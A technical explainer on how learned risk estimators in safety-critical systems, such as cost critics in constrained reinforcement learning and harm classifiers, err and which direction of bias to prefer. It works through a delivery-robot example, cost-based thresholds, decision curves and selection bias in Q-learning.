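# Which Direction Learned Risk Estimators Should Be Biased in Safety-Critical Systems

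## What a learned risk estimator is and how it can be wrong

A learned risk estimator is a machine-learning model that estimates how likely or how large a harm is. Another part of the system usually acts on that estimate. For example, a car brakes when the predicted chance of a collision exceeds a threshold, and a chatbot's filter withholds an answer when the predicted chance of misuse does. The estimate is never exactly right. If it is too high, the system can treat a safe situation as dangerous, and if it is too low, the system can miss a real danger. Designers can shift the balance between these errors with a safety margin, which they add to the estimate or subtract from the threshold. The right direction for the margin depends first on what the model predicts.

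### Classifiers, value functions and cost critics

The simplest estimator is a classifier that takes a description of the current situation, such as a camera image, and outputs a probability of harm. Training adjusts the classifier until its probabilities fit past cases that people have labelled harmful or harmless.

Value functions and cost critics come from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial how to act over many steps. It learns a policy, a rule that picks an action in each situation, and receives a reward at every step, a number that scores progress on the task. A value function predicts the total reward still to come. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines it as the expected sum of rewards when the policy starts from a given state. Most methods also multiply each reward by a discount factor γ, slightly below 1, once for each step of delay, so a reward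 two steps away counts γ² as much as one received now.

A cost critic makes the same kind of prediction about harm. A critic is a learned prediction used to grade a policy's actions during training. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (Gao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) defines the cost critic like a value function, but with the reward replaced by a cost, a second number that the environment returns at each step (1 for a collision, say, and 0 otherwise). A cost critic can be much like a classifier. If the only cost is a 1 at the moment of failure, failure ends the trip and no discount applies, then the expected total cost is the probability of failure. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (2020) describes a critic that predicts this probability and is deliberately trained to overestimate it.

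With both predictions available, a designer can ask for as much reward as possible within a limit on harm. Liu, Zhang and Cong (2026), in *SGPC*, state the goal in its standard form:

maximise E[Q_r] subject to E[Q_c] ≤ d

Here Q_r is the total future reward from a state and action, Q_c is the total future cost, E is the average over starting states and actions, and d is the limit. Because the limit applies to the average cost, a policy that has ten collisions on every tenth trip and none on the others meets a limit of one collision per trip.

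The usual way to solve this problem weights cost by a multiplier λ. The policy maximises Q_r − λQ_c, while λ rises when the predicted cost is above d and falls when it is below. A learned cost critic is therefore used both to compare actions and to set λ. If its estimates are 3 units too low everywhere, the comparison between actions at a given λ stays the same, because every estimate shifts equally, but λ is adjusted wrongly. With a limit of 10, λ starts to fall when the predicted cost drops below 10, even though the true cost is still about 13, and the policy settles near 13. Liu and colleagues similarly warn that an overall offset in the critic shifts the effective threshold in their own method, which checks single actions against d.

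### Bootstrapping

A critic has to learn totals that lie in the future, and there are two ways to supply them. Monte Carlo estimation waits. When the trip is over, the training program adds up the costs that followed each state and moves the prediction for that state towards the sum. The alternative is temporal-difference learning, which does not wait for the end. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, call its central device bootstrapping: the update uses other learned estimates in place of the complete outcome. For a cost critic the target after a single step is

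c + γQ_c(s′, a′)

that is, the cost c of the step just taken plus the discounted prediction for the next state s′ and next action a′. The program moves the current prediction some way towards this target and goes on to the next step.

In an example from Murphy, a corridor has three squares with a reward of 1 beyond the last, γ is 0.9, and all predictions start at zero. After the first run, only the last square has a correct prediction, 1. The second run raises the middle square's prediction to 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, and the third raises the first square's to 0.81. If the corridor ends in a collision instead of a reward, the same updates spread the predicted harm back to the squares from which a robot could still turn round.

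Errors spread backward in the same way. If the prediction for the last square is 0.5 when it should be 1, the prediction for the middle square will become 0.45 and the one for the first 0.405, even though neither update adds an error of its own. An inherited error shrinks a little with each step back, but errors can build up when each update adds a new one of the same sign. If the update for each square adds an underestimate of 0.1, the prediction for the last square will be 0.1 too low, the middle one 0.19 and the first 0.27. *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) identifies this as a danger for cost critics in particular, since an underestimated cost becomes the learning target for other states and actions. Designers accept the risk because bootstrapping usually needs much less experience than Monte Carlo estimation.

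### A delivery robot and its errors

A robot that carries parcels along pavements either stops or drives on whenever something might be in its way, such as a child near the kerb or a van backing out of a drive. Such robots are already in service, and Gammelli and colleagues include one made by Starship among their pictured examples of working autonomous robots. If the robot meets 10,000 such situations and driving on would cause harm in 100 of them, the base rate, the share of all cases that are truly dangerous, is 1%.

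A classifier assigns each situation a probability of harm, and the robot stops when that probability exceeds a threshold. Stopping for a real danger is a hit, driving on into one is a miss, and stopping in a safe situation is a false alarm. The figures below are invented, but a single estimator with accurate probabilities could produce all three rows.

| Threshold | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Drives on, safely |
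|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 80 | 20 | 198 | 9,702 |
| 0.02 | 90 | 10 | 495 | 9,405 |
| 0.004 | 98 | 2 | 1,980 | 7,920 |

Because the base rate is so low, overall accuracy is close to useless here. A robot that never stopped would make the right choice in 9,900 of the 10,000 situations (99%). At a threshold of 0.02, the robot makes the right choice in only about 95% of them, but it avoids 90 of the 100 harms. Even at the highest threshold in the table, most stops (198 of 278) are needless because safe situations are so much more common.

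As the threshold gets lower, avoiding each additional harm also adds more false alarms. Lowering it from 0.20 to 0.02 avoids 10 more harms and adds 297 false alarms, or about 30 per harm avoided. The next step down avoids 8 more harms and adds 1,485 false alarms, or about 186 per harm avoided. Whether either change is worthwhile depends on how much worse a collision is than a needless stop.

So far we have assumed that the probabilities are accurate, but real estimates have errors from both bias and variance. Bias is the average signed gap between the estimate and the true value. Measuring it requires an independent estimate of the true value. Gao and colleagues, for instance, ran the policy for 1,000 episodes and averaged the costs it incurred. A bias acts much like a change of threshold. If the robot's classifier reports half of every true probability, a threshold set at 0.02 is effectively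 0.04, and the robot will miss dangers that its designers thought they had covered.

Variance is the scatter that would appear if engineers retrained the model on fresh samples of the same kind of data. It can cause harm even when the estimator is unbiased. Suppose the true risk at a certain driveway is 0.03, and that retrained models report 0.01 half the time and 0.05 the other half. The average is right, but with a threshold of 0.02, the robot would continue without stopping under half of the models. Adding a margin of 0.016 to every estimate would fix this driveway, since 0.026 and 0.066 both exceed the threshold. But it is also the same as moving from the second row of the table to the third, which adds 1,485 needless stops elsewhere, because the margin also applies in places where these errors don't occur.

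### Ignorance and chance

Whether a margin is the right response also depends on why the estimate is uncertain. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) compares a coin toss with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who knows no Swahili may assign even odds in both cases. A dictionary would resolve the uncertainty about the word, but more information wouldn't help predict the coin toss. The literature calls uncertainty that comes from chance aleatoric and uncertainty that comes from lack of knowledge epistemic.

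The robot faces both kinds of uncertainty. A child at the kerb may or may not step out, and even a perfect model could give only a probability, which the threshold already takes into account. But if the model gives a probability of 0.01 for a mobility scooter and its data includes very few of them, the estimate itself is unreliable. A temporary margin makes sense in that case, and it can shrink as more scooters are added to the data. The boundary between the two kinds can also move. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show two groups of cases that overlap on one measurement but separate cleanly when a second is added, so a new sensor can let the model learn to predict what had looked like chance.

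More data does not always reduce ignorance. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) constructs a case with two regions. Outcomes in the first are fair coin flips, while a hidden switch determines the outcome in the second. All the training data come from the first region, and collecting more there reveals nothing about the switch, though a single observation from the second region would reveal its setting. For the robot, the first region might be dry weather and the second ice. A fleet that has only driven in the dry can double its records without learning how it brakes on ice. Young also proves that disagreement among several trained models, a common gauge of ignorance, can fall to zero under some training conditions while this kind of uncertainty does not shrink at all. A safety margin that shrinks as records accumulate, or as the models come to agree, could therefore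 vanish in the conditions where the robot needs it.

### The sign rule

Since a value function predicts reward and a cost critic predicts harm, the cautious choice is to err toward underestimating the first and overestimating the second. This is easy to get wrong in practice because the two predictions have the same form, so a technique designed for one will run on the other without raising an error.

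Suppose two critics give estimates of 8 and 12 for the same action. Using 8 is cautious if they are estimating reward but reckless if they are estimating harm, in which case the cautious choice is 12. Similarly, for classifiers, the cautious choice is the higher estimate if they predict the probability of harm and the lower estimate if they predict the probability of being safe.

Taking the minimum of two critics became familiar through TD3, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that trains two reward critics and uses the lower estimate to counter overestimation. Goodall and Belardinelli (2023), in *Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration*, deliberately did the same with two cost critics. Their critics were part of a shield, a component that hands control to a safer backup policy when it predicts a violation, and they wanted to reduce overestimated costs and the excessive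 caution that follows. Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, also built a shield, but they took the maximum over several cost critics to lower the risk of underestimating future cost. They compared this maximum with the remaining budget for harm.

Under the rule, subtracting 5 from the predicted reward of every action doesn't change which one ranks highest, but subtracting 5 from every predicted cost can let actions that were over the limit pass. *Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) treats this as the core difference between the critics. Errors in the reward critic are harmless as long as it ranks the actions correctly, while an underestimated cost may lead to an unsafe policy. With a separate cost limit, a designer may even want reward estimates that are too high. The algorithm in *Safety by Design* (2026) uses optimistic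 reward estimates to encourage exploration and pessimistic cost estimates. If there is no separate limit and penalties for harm are part of the reward, a low reward estimate is the system's only protection.

A system can also be biased in different directions at different points. Goodall and Belardinelli's shield aims for a 90% probability that the coming steps are safe. Because its estimate may be off by 0.09, it lets the ordinary policy act only when the estimate reaches 0.99. This threshold makes the decision more cautious, while a minimum inside the critic lowers predicted harm. In the game Seaquest, violations fell from 15,697 without the shield to 4,889 with it. The comparison, with one training run for each condition, tested only the whole shield against no shield, so it cannot separate the effect of the minimum from that of the stricter threshold.

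Advice to "err on the side of caution" therefore leaves most of the design open. Because the estimates are imperfect, the designer still has to decide which error to prefer, how strongly to prefer it, and where in the system to apply that preference.

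## Weighing a false alarm against a missed hazard

How strongly a designer should prefer one error to the other depends on how bad each one is. Let C_false be how much worse it is to stop than to drive on when the way is safe, and let C_miss be how much worse it is to drive on than to stop when the danger is real. Both must be in the same unit, such as money or minutes of delay.

### From two costs to a threshold

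Suppose the delivery robot faces a situation in which driving on would cause harm with probability p. Stopping is the wrong choice with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p)C_false. Driving on has an expected cost of pC_miss. The robot should therefore stop when

pC_miss > (1 − p)C_false

which rearranges to

p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

The right-hand side is the threshold. If a needless stop costs 1 unit and driving into a real danger costs 99, the threshold is 1/100, or 1%. Costs of 10 and 990 would give the same threshold because only the ratio matters. The base rate does not appear in the formula because p already reflects it. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff et al., 2025) proves that no other threshold has a lower expected cost if the classifier's probabilities match the observed frequencies, harm is as common in service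 as it was in training, and each decision is independent of the others.

We can use these costs to compare the three thresholds in the robot's table. At 0.02, the 10 misses and 495 false alarms total 990 + 495 = 1,485 units. The total rises to 2,178 units at both 0.20, mostly from misses, and 0.004, mostly from false alarms. Always stopping would total 9,900 units, as would never stopping.

### What a biased estimate costs

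If the estimator reports every risk at half its true value, the robot's effective threshold rises from 1% to 2%. At a true risk of 1.5%, the robot drives on, for an expected loss of 0.015 × 99 = 1.485 units. The expected loss from stopping would have been 0.985 units, so the bias adds 0.5 units of expected loss on that decision.

An estimator that doubles every risk makes the robot stop whenever the true risk exceeds 0.5%. At a true risk of 0.75%, the robot stops, with an expected loss of 0.9925 units. Driving on would have had an expected loss of 0.7425, so stopping is worse by 0.25. In effect, halving the risk estimates weights a miss as heavily as 49 needless stops, and doubling them weights it as heavily as 199.

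The underestimate therefore looks worse per decision. But a bias causes no loss unless it changes the decision, which is why *A framework for quantifying net benefits of alternative prognostic models* finds that errors matter most for risks close to the threshold. Halving the estimate changes the decision only for true risks between 1% and 2%, and doubling it only for those between 0.5% and 1%. If situations are spread evenly within each band, the average loss is 0.5 units for halving and 0.25 for doubling, so doubling causes more total loss when the lower band holds more than twice as many situations as the upper one.

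That is quite likely when danger is rare. If 40 of the robot's 10,000 situations have a risk between 1% and 2% and 400 have a risk between 0.5% and 1%, halving the risk estimates causes a loss of 20 units and doubling them causes a loss of 100. Halving could be the worse bias outside a school, where more situations carry a substantial risk. To know which bias is worse, a designer needs the number of cases on each side of the threshold and the losses from a false alarm and a missed hazard.

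Real biases can be much larger than a factor of two. *Development and validation of an interpretable machine learning model* (2026) describes a model that predicts coronary aneurysms in patients with Kawasaki disease, an inflammation of the blood vessels. The developers oversampled the rare cases in training, and the model then predicted about 18 times as many aneurysms as occurred. A simple correction for the true frequency brought the ratio to 1.

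### Quantities instead of yes-or-no events

Some estimators predict an amount, such as the distance the robot needs to stop on wet pavement. Instead of setting a threshold, the designer has to choose which single number the estimator should report when the true distance is uncertain.

Suppose each centimetre of underestimation costs 9 units and each centimetre of overestimation costs 1. Raising the estimate by a centimetre saves 9 units if the true distance is longer and wastes 1 if it is shorter. Raising it therefore pays until the chance that the true distance is longer has dropped to one in ten. The best estimate is the 90th percentile, since 9/(9 + 1) = 0.9. Statisticians call this way of charging for errors the pinball loss. For a true value y and an estimate q it is

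9(y − q) if y > q, and q − y otherwise

A model trained to minimise this loss learns to predict the 90th percentile instead of the average. If the stopping distance follows a normal distribution with a mean of 400 cm and a standard deviation of 50 cm, the model should report about 464 cm. With a standard deviation of 100 cm it should report about 528 cm, so the margin above the mean grows in proportion to the standard deviation.

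The pinball loss charges the same for the thirtieth centimetre of error as for the first, but the harm from overrunning may rise much faster than that. The LINEX loss, which Varian introduced in 1975 and Zellner developed in 1986, covers such cases. With d = y − q and a positive constant a, it is proportional to

e^(ad) − ad − 1

Under this formula, the penalty for an underestimate grows exponentially, while the penalty for a large overestimate grows roughly linearly. For a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the best estimate is the mean plus a margin of aσ²/2. If a is 0.02 per centimetre, the margin is 25 cm when σ is 50 cm and 100 cm when σ is 100 cm. Doubling σ quadruples the margin, whereas it would only double the margin under the pinball loss. The choice between the two losses can therefore matter most in unfamiliar conditions, where uncertainty is greatest.

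### The general argument for erring towards alarms

Biologists have used the same reasoning to explain why living things often react to dangers that aren't there. *The smoke detector principle* (Nesse, 2018) applies it to defences such as cough, vomiting and panic. In Nesse's example, someone hears a noise that might be a lion. Fleeing uses 100 calories and an attack does harm equivalent to 10,000, so fleeing is worthwhile whenever the chance of a lion is above 1%.

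Nesse divides 100 by 10,000, which gives the same 1% threshold as the formula above. Fleeing uses 100 calories even when the lion is real, so a miss is 9,900 calories worse than a hit, and the formula gives 100/(100 + 9,900). False alarms make up 99% of responses only for noises right at the threshold. Nesse infers that figure for all responses, but louder or closer noises are more likely to be lions. In the robot's table, 85% of stops are needless at a threshold of 0.02 and 95% at 0.004, so the figure at 0.01 would lie in between.

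Haselton and Buss (2000), in *Error Management Theory*, extend the argument to human judgement. Where one error was consistently more harmful over evolutionary history, they expect natural selection to have favoured minds that make the less harmful error more often, even if they make more errors in total. They hold that engineers should build systems on the same principle. Which error is less harmful depends on the setting. Fire alarms are designed to favour false alarms over misses, but scientists set their statistical tests to favour misses, because they usually regard a false discovery as worse than a missed one.

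None of this shows that an estimator should exaggerate risk. In *The Subtleties of Error Management*, McKay and Efferson (2010) distinguish a biased rule for acting from a biased belief, and argue that when one error does more harm than the other, this normally justifies only the biased rule. For someone who hears an object approaching, expecting it too early is safer than expecting it too late, but estimating its arrival accurately and getting ready in advance is better still. A biased belief helps only if something prevents an accurate one. Johnson et al. (2013), who defend error management theory, also include this condition when they describe biases as the best way to manage errors under cognitive and evolutionary constraints.

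Experimental evidence also favours keeping the risk estimate separate from the decision. *The evolution of distorted beliefs vs. mistaken choices under asymmetric error costs* (Efferson, McKay and Fehr, 2020) reports that unequal costs changed people's choices, while a cue meant to trigger biased perception had no detectable effect. This was one experiment with one cue, so it does not rule out biased perception elsewhere.

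For the robot, the practical danger is counting the harm of a collision twice. If an engineer sets the threshold at 1% because collisions are harmful, then doubles every estimate for the same reason, the effective threshold becomes 0.5%. The exception for constrained beliefs may still apply to learned estimators, which often have little data on the situations that matter. In that case, the margin is there because of a known weakness in the estimate, so its size should depend on that weakness and not on how harmful a collision would be.

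### When alarms are expensive or cases are linked

The smoke detector argument assumes that false alarms do little harm, which depends on what the system does in response. *Development and external validation of an interpretable machine learning model* (2026) reports on a model that predicts which neurocritical care patients will die in hospital. When the researchers tested it on outside data, nearly 70% of the patients it classed as high risk survived. That may be acceptable if doctors respond with closer monitoring, but if they limit treatment, a false alarm could cause a patient's death. The researchers warn against using the threshold to limit treatment. A risk estimator therefore needs a separate threshold for each action based on its predictions.

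The harm from the robot's errors varies in a similar way. A needless stop on the pavement delays a parcel, but one halfway across a road leaves the robot in front of traffic. If the stop in the road does 33 units of harm instead of 1, and a missed hazard still does 99, the threshold for stopping rises from 1% to 25%. False alarms also do more harm if people who hear too many of them stop responding.

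The argument also assumes that each case can be judged separately. If a remote operator can check only 20 alarms an hour and the robots send 60, a fixed threshold no longer determines which alarms get checked, and the estimator's usefulness depends on whether it ranks the most dangerous situations highest. Flores and colleagues recommend different performance measures for such quotas. The harm from a stop can also depend on how many other robots have stopped. One stopped robot is a nuisance, but ten in the same street may block it.

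Pooling observations can sometimes reduce the need for bias. In the simulations of *Avoiding costly mistakes in groups*, individuals and small groups evolved a strong bias towards alarms when misses caused large losses. Large cooperative groups did best with almost no bias, because pooling their observations let them catch most dangers with few false alarms. In the model of *Environmental complexity and regularity shape the evolution of cognition*, the best bias depends on the difference between the losses from the two errors, while the best investment in telling danger from safety depends on their sum. If collisions and unnecessary stops both cause very large losses, moving the threshold will do little, and the money is better spent on another sensor.

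### Where the costs come from

People can often say how many false alarms they would accept to prevent one collision, even if they find it hard to say what a collision is worth. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who would do no more than 10 biopsies to find one aggressive prostate cancer. That means accepting up to 9 needless biopsies per cancer, so the risk threshold for a biopsy is 10%. The guide also suggests starting from risks where the decision is obvious, such as 2% and 98%, and moving inward until the doctor is no longer sure.

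The risk threshold for acting should depend on how well the action works. Vickers and colleagues describe a drug that lowers the risk of a heart attack by a tenth but gives 1% of patients an equally harmful side effect. The drug is worth taking only if the patient's risk of a heart attack is above 10%. If it lowered that risk by a fifth, the threshold would be 5%. For the robot, suppose that stopping carries a loss of 1 unit, whether or not there was a hazard, and a collision carries a loss of 100. If stopping always prevents the collision, C_miss is 100 − 1 = 99 and the threshold is 1%. If it prevents only half of collisions, C_miss falls to 50 − 1 = 49 and the threshold rises to 2%.

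Costs must also be measured from the same baseline. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, criticises a table published with a German dataset on bank loans. The table assigns a cost of 5 to a loan that defaults, 1 to refusing a customer who would have repaid, and 0 to the other two outcomes. But the bank has the same money after refusing either kind of customer, so both refusals should have the same cost. This mistake makes the totals wrong but leaves the threshold at 1/6. Charging the robot 99 units for a collision and also crediting it with 99 units for each collision avoided would be a worse mistake, because it counts the same harm twice and lowers the threshold from 1% to about 0.5%.

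Often the threshold can only be narrowed to a range. *The continuous net benefit* (Benitez-Aurioles, Wynants and colleagues, 2026) gives a heart disease example in which treating someone who needs it gains between 5 and 15 years of healthy life, and treating someone who doesn't loses between 0.1 and 1. The threshold could then be anywhere from 0.7% to 17%. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)* advises researchers to agree on a range with clinical experts and patient groups before they look at the model's performance, so that they can't pick the range that makes it look best.

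A deployed system needs one threshold even when the relative weight of a miss is uncertain. Each error adds to the expected loss in proportion to its weight, so a designer can average the possible weights and apply the formula to the result. Averaging the thresholds gives a different, worse answer. If a miss is equally likely to be worth 49 or 199 needless stops, the two thresholds are 2% and 0.5%, which average 1.25%. The average weight is 124, which gives a threshold of 0.8%. Elkan recommends applying the weights in this way after ordinary training, although Komisarenko and Kull (2025), in *Cost-Sensitive Classification with Cost Uncertainty*, report better results from building uncertain weights into training.

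### Comparing estimators when the threshold is uncertain

Decision curve analysis shows whether an estimator is useful across a range of thresholds. It scores the estimator at each threshold t by its net benefit:

net benefit = hits/n − (false alarms/n) × t/(1 − t)

Here n is the number of cases, and t/(1 − t) is the price of a false alarm measured in hits. At a threshold of 2%, for example, a false alarm costs 1/49 of a hit. The analyst plots this score against t, along with the scores for acting in every case and in none. Multiplying by 10,000 gives these results for the robot:

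| Threshold | Implied cost of a miss, in false alarms | Estimator | Always stop | Never stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 4 | 30.5 | −2,375 | 0 |
| 0.02 | 49 | 79.9 | −102 | 0 |
| 0.004 | 249 | 90.0 | 60.2 | 0 |

The estimator scores best in every row, so the operator can tell it is worth using without knowing exactly how bad each kind of error is. Scores can only be compared within a row. *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (Millard, Sperrin and colleagues, 2025) explains that scores at different thresholds can't in general be compared or added up, because each threshold gives false alarms a different weight relative to missed hazards. Vickers and colleagues also warn against picking the threshold where the curve looks best, since the threshold has to be based on how bad each error is.

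Decision curves show biases that other measures miss. A common measure, the area under the curve (AUC), is the chance that a randomly chosen dangerous case gets a higher estimate than a randomly chosen safe one. Dividing every estimate by 10 leaves the AUC unchanged, but Vickers and colleagues point out that a patient with a 40% risk of cancer would then hear that it was 4% and decline a biopsy. Millard and colleagues suggest plotting a second curve showing the best net benefit the model could reach with corrected probabilities. The gap between the curves is the net benefit lost to miscalibration.

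*Why decision curves cross treat-all and treat-none* (Hoessly, 2026) reduces the comparison to two checks. An estimator is better than never acting if the share of real dangers among the cases it flags is above the threshold, and better than always acting if the share among the remaining cases is below it. At a threshold of 2%, the robot's estimator passes both checks, because 15% of the flagged cases and 0.1% of the remaining cases are real dangers.

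Hoessly's analysis also helps show which direction of bias to watch for. Overestimates are most likely to make an estimator worse than never acting when the threshold is above the base rate, and underestimates are most likely to make it worse than always acting when the threshold is below the base rate. With a base rate of 1%, a designer whose costs give a threshold of 5% should worry more about overestimates, and one whose costs give 0.2% should worry more about underestimates.

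When a single score covers a range of thresholds, the range needs to be chosen with care. The Brier score, the average squared gap between predicted probabilities and outcomes, gives equal weight to every threshold from 0 to 1, including many that nobody would use. Flores and colleagues restrict it to an interval of plausible thresholds. They tested this on the decision to prescribe tamoxifen, a drug that can prevent breast cancer. Experts have proposed thresholds of 1.66%, 2% and 3% for that decision. Of the four models compared, one tuned to 2% had the worst ordinary Brier score (0.0415, against 0.0263 for the others) but the best score when the interval was restricted to 1.66% to 3% (0.000545, against 0.000662).

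Using the restricted score still requires an assumption about the stakes at each threshold. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues imagine one group of patients for whom treatment hardly matters, with a threshold of 10%, and another for whom it is a matter of life and death, with a threshold of 11%. A plain average would weight both groups equally.

### Signs that the costs are wrong

A threshold of t implies that a miss is (1 − t)/t times as bad as a false alarm. Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers (2017), in *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests or prediction models*, note that a 5% threshold treats an untreated disease as 19 times worse than an unnecessary treatment. *A local outpatient practice-level prediction model for short-term psychiatric emergency presentation* (2026) states the ratio its own threshold implies, valuing a false alarm at about an eleventh of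 a correct one. If a robot company describes a collision as 1,000 times worse than a needless stop but runs its fleet at a 2% threshold, it is acting as if a collision were only 49 times worse.

Another sign is that the extra alarms cause more needless stops per harm avoided than the operator would accept. If the operator would accept at most 99, lowering the robot's threshold from 0.02 to 0.004 is a mistake, because it adds about 186 needless stops for each extra harm avoided.

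Operators may complain about false alarms because the threshold gives too much weight to collisions or because the estimator exaggerates risk. Cases just above the threshold can show which explanation is right. Where the robot's estimates are around 1.25%, about one situation in 80 should be dangerous. If far fewer are, the estimates are too high and the estimator needs correcting. If the rate is right and the operator still considers those stops a waste, the operator considers one collision less bad than 79 needless stops, and the threshold should be raised.

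Giving collisions an extreme weight can also make the system useless. If even the clearest stretch of pavement carries a 0.01% risk of collision, counting a collision as worse than 9,999 needless stops would keep the robot parked. A company that sends it out anyway is using a lower weight than the one it states, and should either set the threshold from that lower weight or keep the robot off the pavement.

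## Measuring which way an estimator already errs

Before adding a margin, a designer needs to know which way the estimator already errs and by how much. The direction is often predictable because a system acts on the options that look safest, and an option can look safest because the estimator has underestimated its risk.

### How choosing creates bias

Suppose the delivery robot can take any of ten actions, each with a true expected cost of 10. The critic's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2, so every estimate is unbiased. The lowest of the ten estimates will be about 6.9 on average. If the limit is 8, an action with that estimate passes, although its true expected cost is 10.

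The general result is easy to derive. Let Q(a) be the true cost of action a and Q̂(a) an unbiased estimate of it. The lowest estimate can't be higher than the estimate for any particular action b, so on average it can't be higher than Q(b). That holds for every b, including the action with the lowest true cost, and therefore

E[min Q̂(a)] ≤ min Q(a)

Reversing the signs shows that the highest of several noisy reward estimates is too high on average. Both errors are in the reckless direction.

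A cost limit has a similar effect even if the robot never looks for the lowest cost. Suppose it takes the most rewarding action among those with an estimated cost below 8. Each of the ten actions has a 16% chance of getting under the limit by luck, so at least one does about 82% of the time. The estimates that pass average just under 7.

Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, worked out the size of the effect for reward. If n actions are equally good and the errors are spread evenly between −ε and ε, the highest estimate is too high by

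ε(n − 1)/(n + 1)

on average. That is a third of ε for two actions and 82% of ε for ten. The bias disappears when the best action is so far ahead that no error could let another overtake it. Thrun and Schwartz therefore expected little bias in games with few good moves and a lot in navigation, where many movements lead to places of about equal merit. A robot choosing between slightly different paths along a pavement has the navigation problem.

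Decision analysts call the same effect the optimizer's curse, a term from Smith and Winkler's *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). Someone who picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect to be disappointed by the result. Smith and Winkler simulated a choice among three options, measuring values in units of the error size. The average disappointment was 0.85 when the options were equally good, 0.54 when their true values were 1 apart, and 0.07 when they were 3 apart.

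These figures come from Smith and Winkler's (2007) correction of an error in their simulation. The original paper reported 0.22 instead of 0.54 for options 1 apart. The lower number matches the gap between the winning estimate and the true value of the best option. The relevant gap is between the winning estimate and the true value of the option chosen, which isn't always the best one. A safety test should likewise compare the estimate with the true risk of the action the system takes.

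Smith and Winkler's remedy is a Bayesian adjustment that pulls each estimate towards the typical value. If the true costs of actions vary around 10 with a standard deviation of 2, and the errors have the same standard deviation, the best guess is halfway between the estimate and 10. An estimate of 6.9, which is under the limit of 8, becomes about 8.5, which is over it. The adjustment's accuracy depends on how well the designer knows the two standard deviations.

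### How the error grows during training

Q-learning, a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm, makes such a choice at every update. Its learning target includes the best estimate among the next actions, which for a cost critic trained to minimise harm is the lowest:

c + γ min Q_c(s′, a′)

Each update therefore adds a new underestimate and also passes on the underestimates already in Q_c.

Suppose every action costs 1 at every step and γ is 0.9, so the true total is always 10. There are again ten actions, but the errors have a standard deviation of only 0.2. Taking the minimum lowers the estimate by about 0.31 at each update. Once the predictions settle, they average about 7.2, and the lowest of the ten is about 6.9. This is as low as in the earlier example, even though the errors are a tenth of the size, because bootstrapping with a γ of 0.9 multiplies the gap by ten.

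Thrun and Schwartz calculated that in a bad case, with five actions per step and a reward of 1 after 60 steps, Q-learning could be expected to fail if the errors in its estimates could exceed about 0.009. They then trained a simulated robot to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle. At a discount factor of 0.98, learning failed completely. One type of neural network often produced values at least 10 too high, although no reward was larger than 1.

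Later algorithms are designed to remove this bias, and some reverse it. Double Q-learning keeps two sets of estimates, using one to pick the action and the other to evaluate it. Wagenbach and Sabatelli (2022), in *Factors of Influence of the Overestimation Bias of Q-Learning*, compared it with Q-learning on a small grid where the true value of the starting square was about 0.36. Q-learning's estimate was 14.43 too high and Double Q-learning's was 7.22 too low. The absolute error alone would show that the error had halved, but not that it had changed direction.

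Such a reversal affects what the system does. In blackjack, Wagenbach and Sabatelli found that underestimated values made the player more defensive, so it stopped drawing cards too early and won less. Underestimation is the cautious direction for a reward critic. In a cost critic, the same method should produce estimates that are too high, because it picks an action using one set of estimates and takes that action's cost from a second set. The second set's estimate is unbiased for the chosen action, whose true cost is at least that of the lowest-cost action.

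Other settings also change the bias. On the same grid, a low fixed learning rate, which makes each update small, reduced Q-learning's error from 14.43 to about 0.1. So a designer can't infer the direction of the bias from the algorithm alone and has to measure it.

### Testing a critic by running the policy

The most direct way to test a cost critic is to compare its predictions with the harm that occurs when the policy runs. An engineer freezes the current policy, chooses a set of starting states, and records the critic's prediction for the action the policy takes in each. The engineer then runs the policy many times from those states, adds up the costs of each run using the critic's discount factor, and averages the totals. If the average prediction is below the average total, the critic underestimates harm.

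The policy has to stay frozen because the critic's predictions apply only to that policy. The predictions should be for the actions the policy takes, since an estimator can be unbiased on average over all actions and still too low for the ones the policy chooses. It also helps to report dangerous areas separately, because a critic that overestimates by 2 in nine-tenths of states and underestimates by 18 in the rest has an average bias of zero.

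Engineers need many runs to tell which way an estimator errs on rare harms. Suppose a critic puts the chance of a collision at 0.5% when it is really 1%. In 1,000 runs the engineer should expect about 10 collisions instead of the predicted 5, but any count from 4 to 16 would be unremarkable, so the test could easily miss that the estimate is off by a factor of two. In 10,000 runs, about 100 collisions against a predicted 50 would leave little doubt that the critic underestimates the risk. For classifiers, engineers can make a similar comparison with a reliability diagram, which plots predicted probabilities against observed frequencies.

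Few operators could accept 100 collisions for a test, so most of these runs take place in simulators. The result applies to the real system only as far as the simulator resembles it.

### Underestimated harm in two standard algorithms

Gao and colleagues ran this test on two standard algorithms for learning under a cost limit. Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) restricts how far each update can move the policy. The PID Lagrangian method adjusts the multiplier λ with a feedback controller. They treated their 1,000-episode averages as the true values and found that both algorithms consistently and significantly underestimated cost during training across several simulated environments.

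The selection effect described above explains this. When a policy goes over its limit, the algorithm pushes it towards actions with low predicted costs, including some whose costs the critic has underestimated. A rewarding but dangerous action can then look safe, and bootstrapping spreads the error to earlier states. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Cost-Constrained Optimistic Exploration* also attributes violations to biased cost estimates, but adds a second cause, exploration that does not account for cost, which correcting the critic would not remove.

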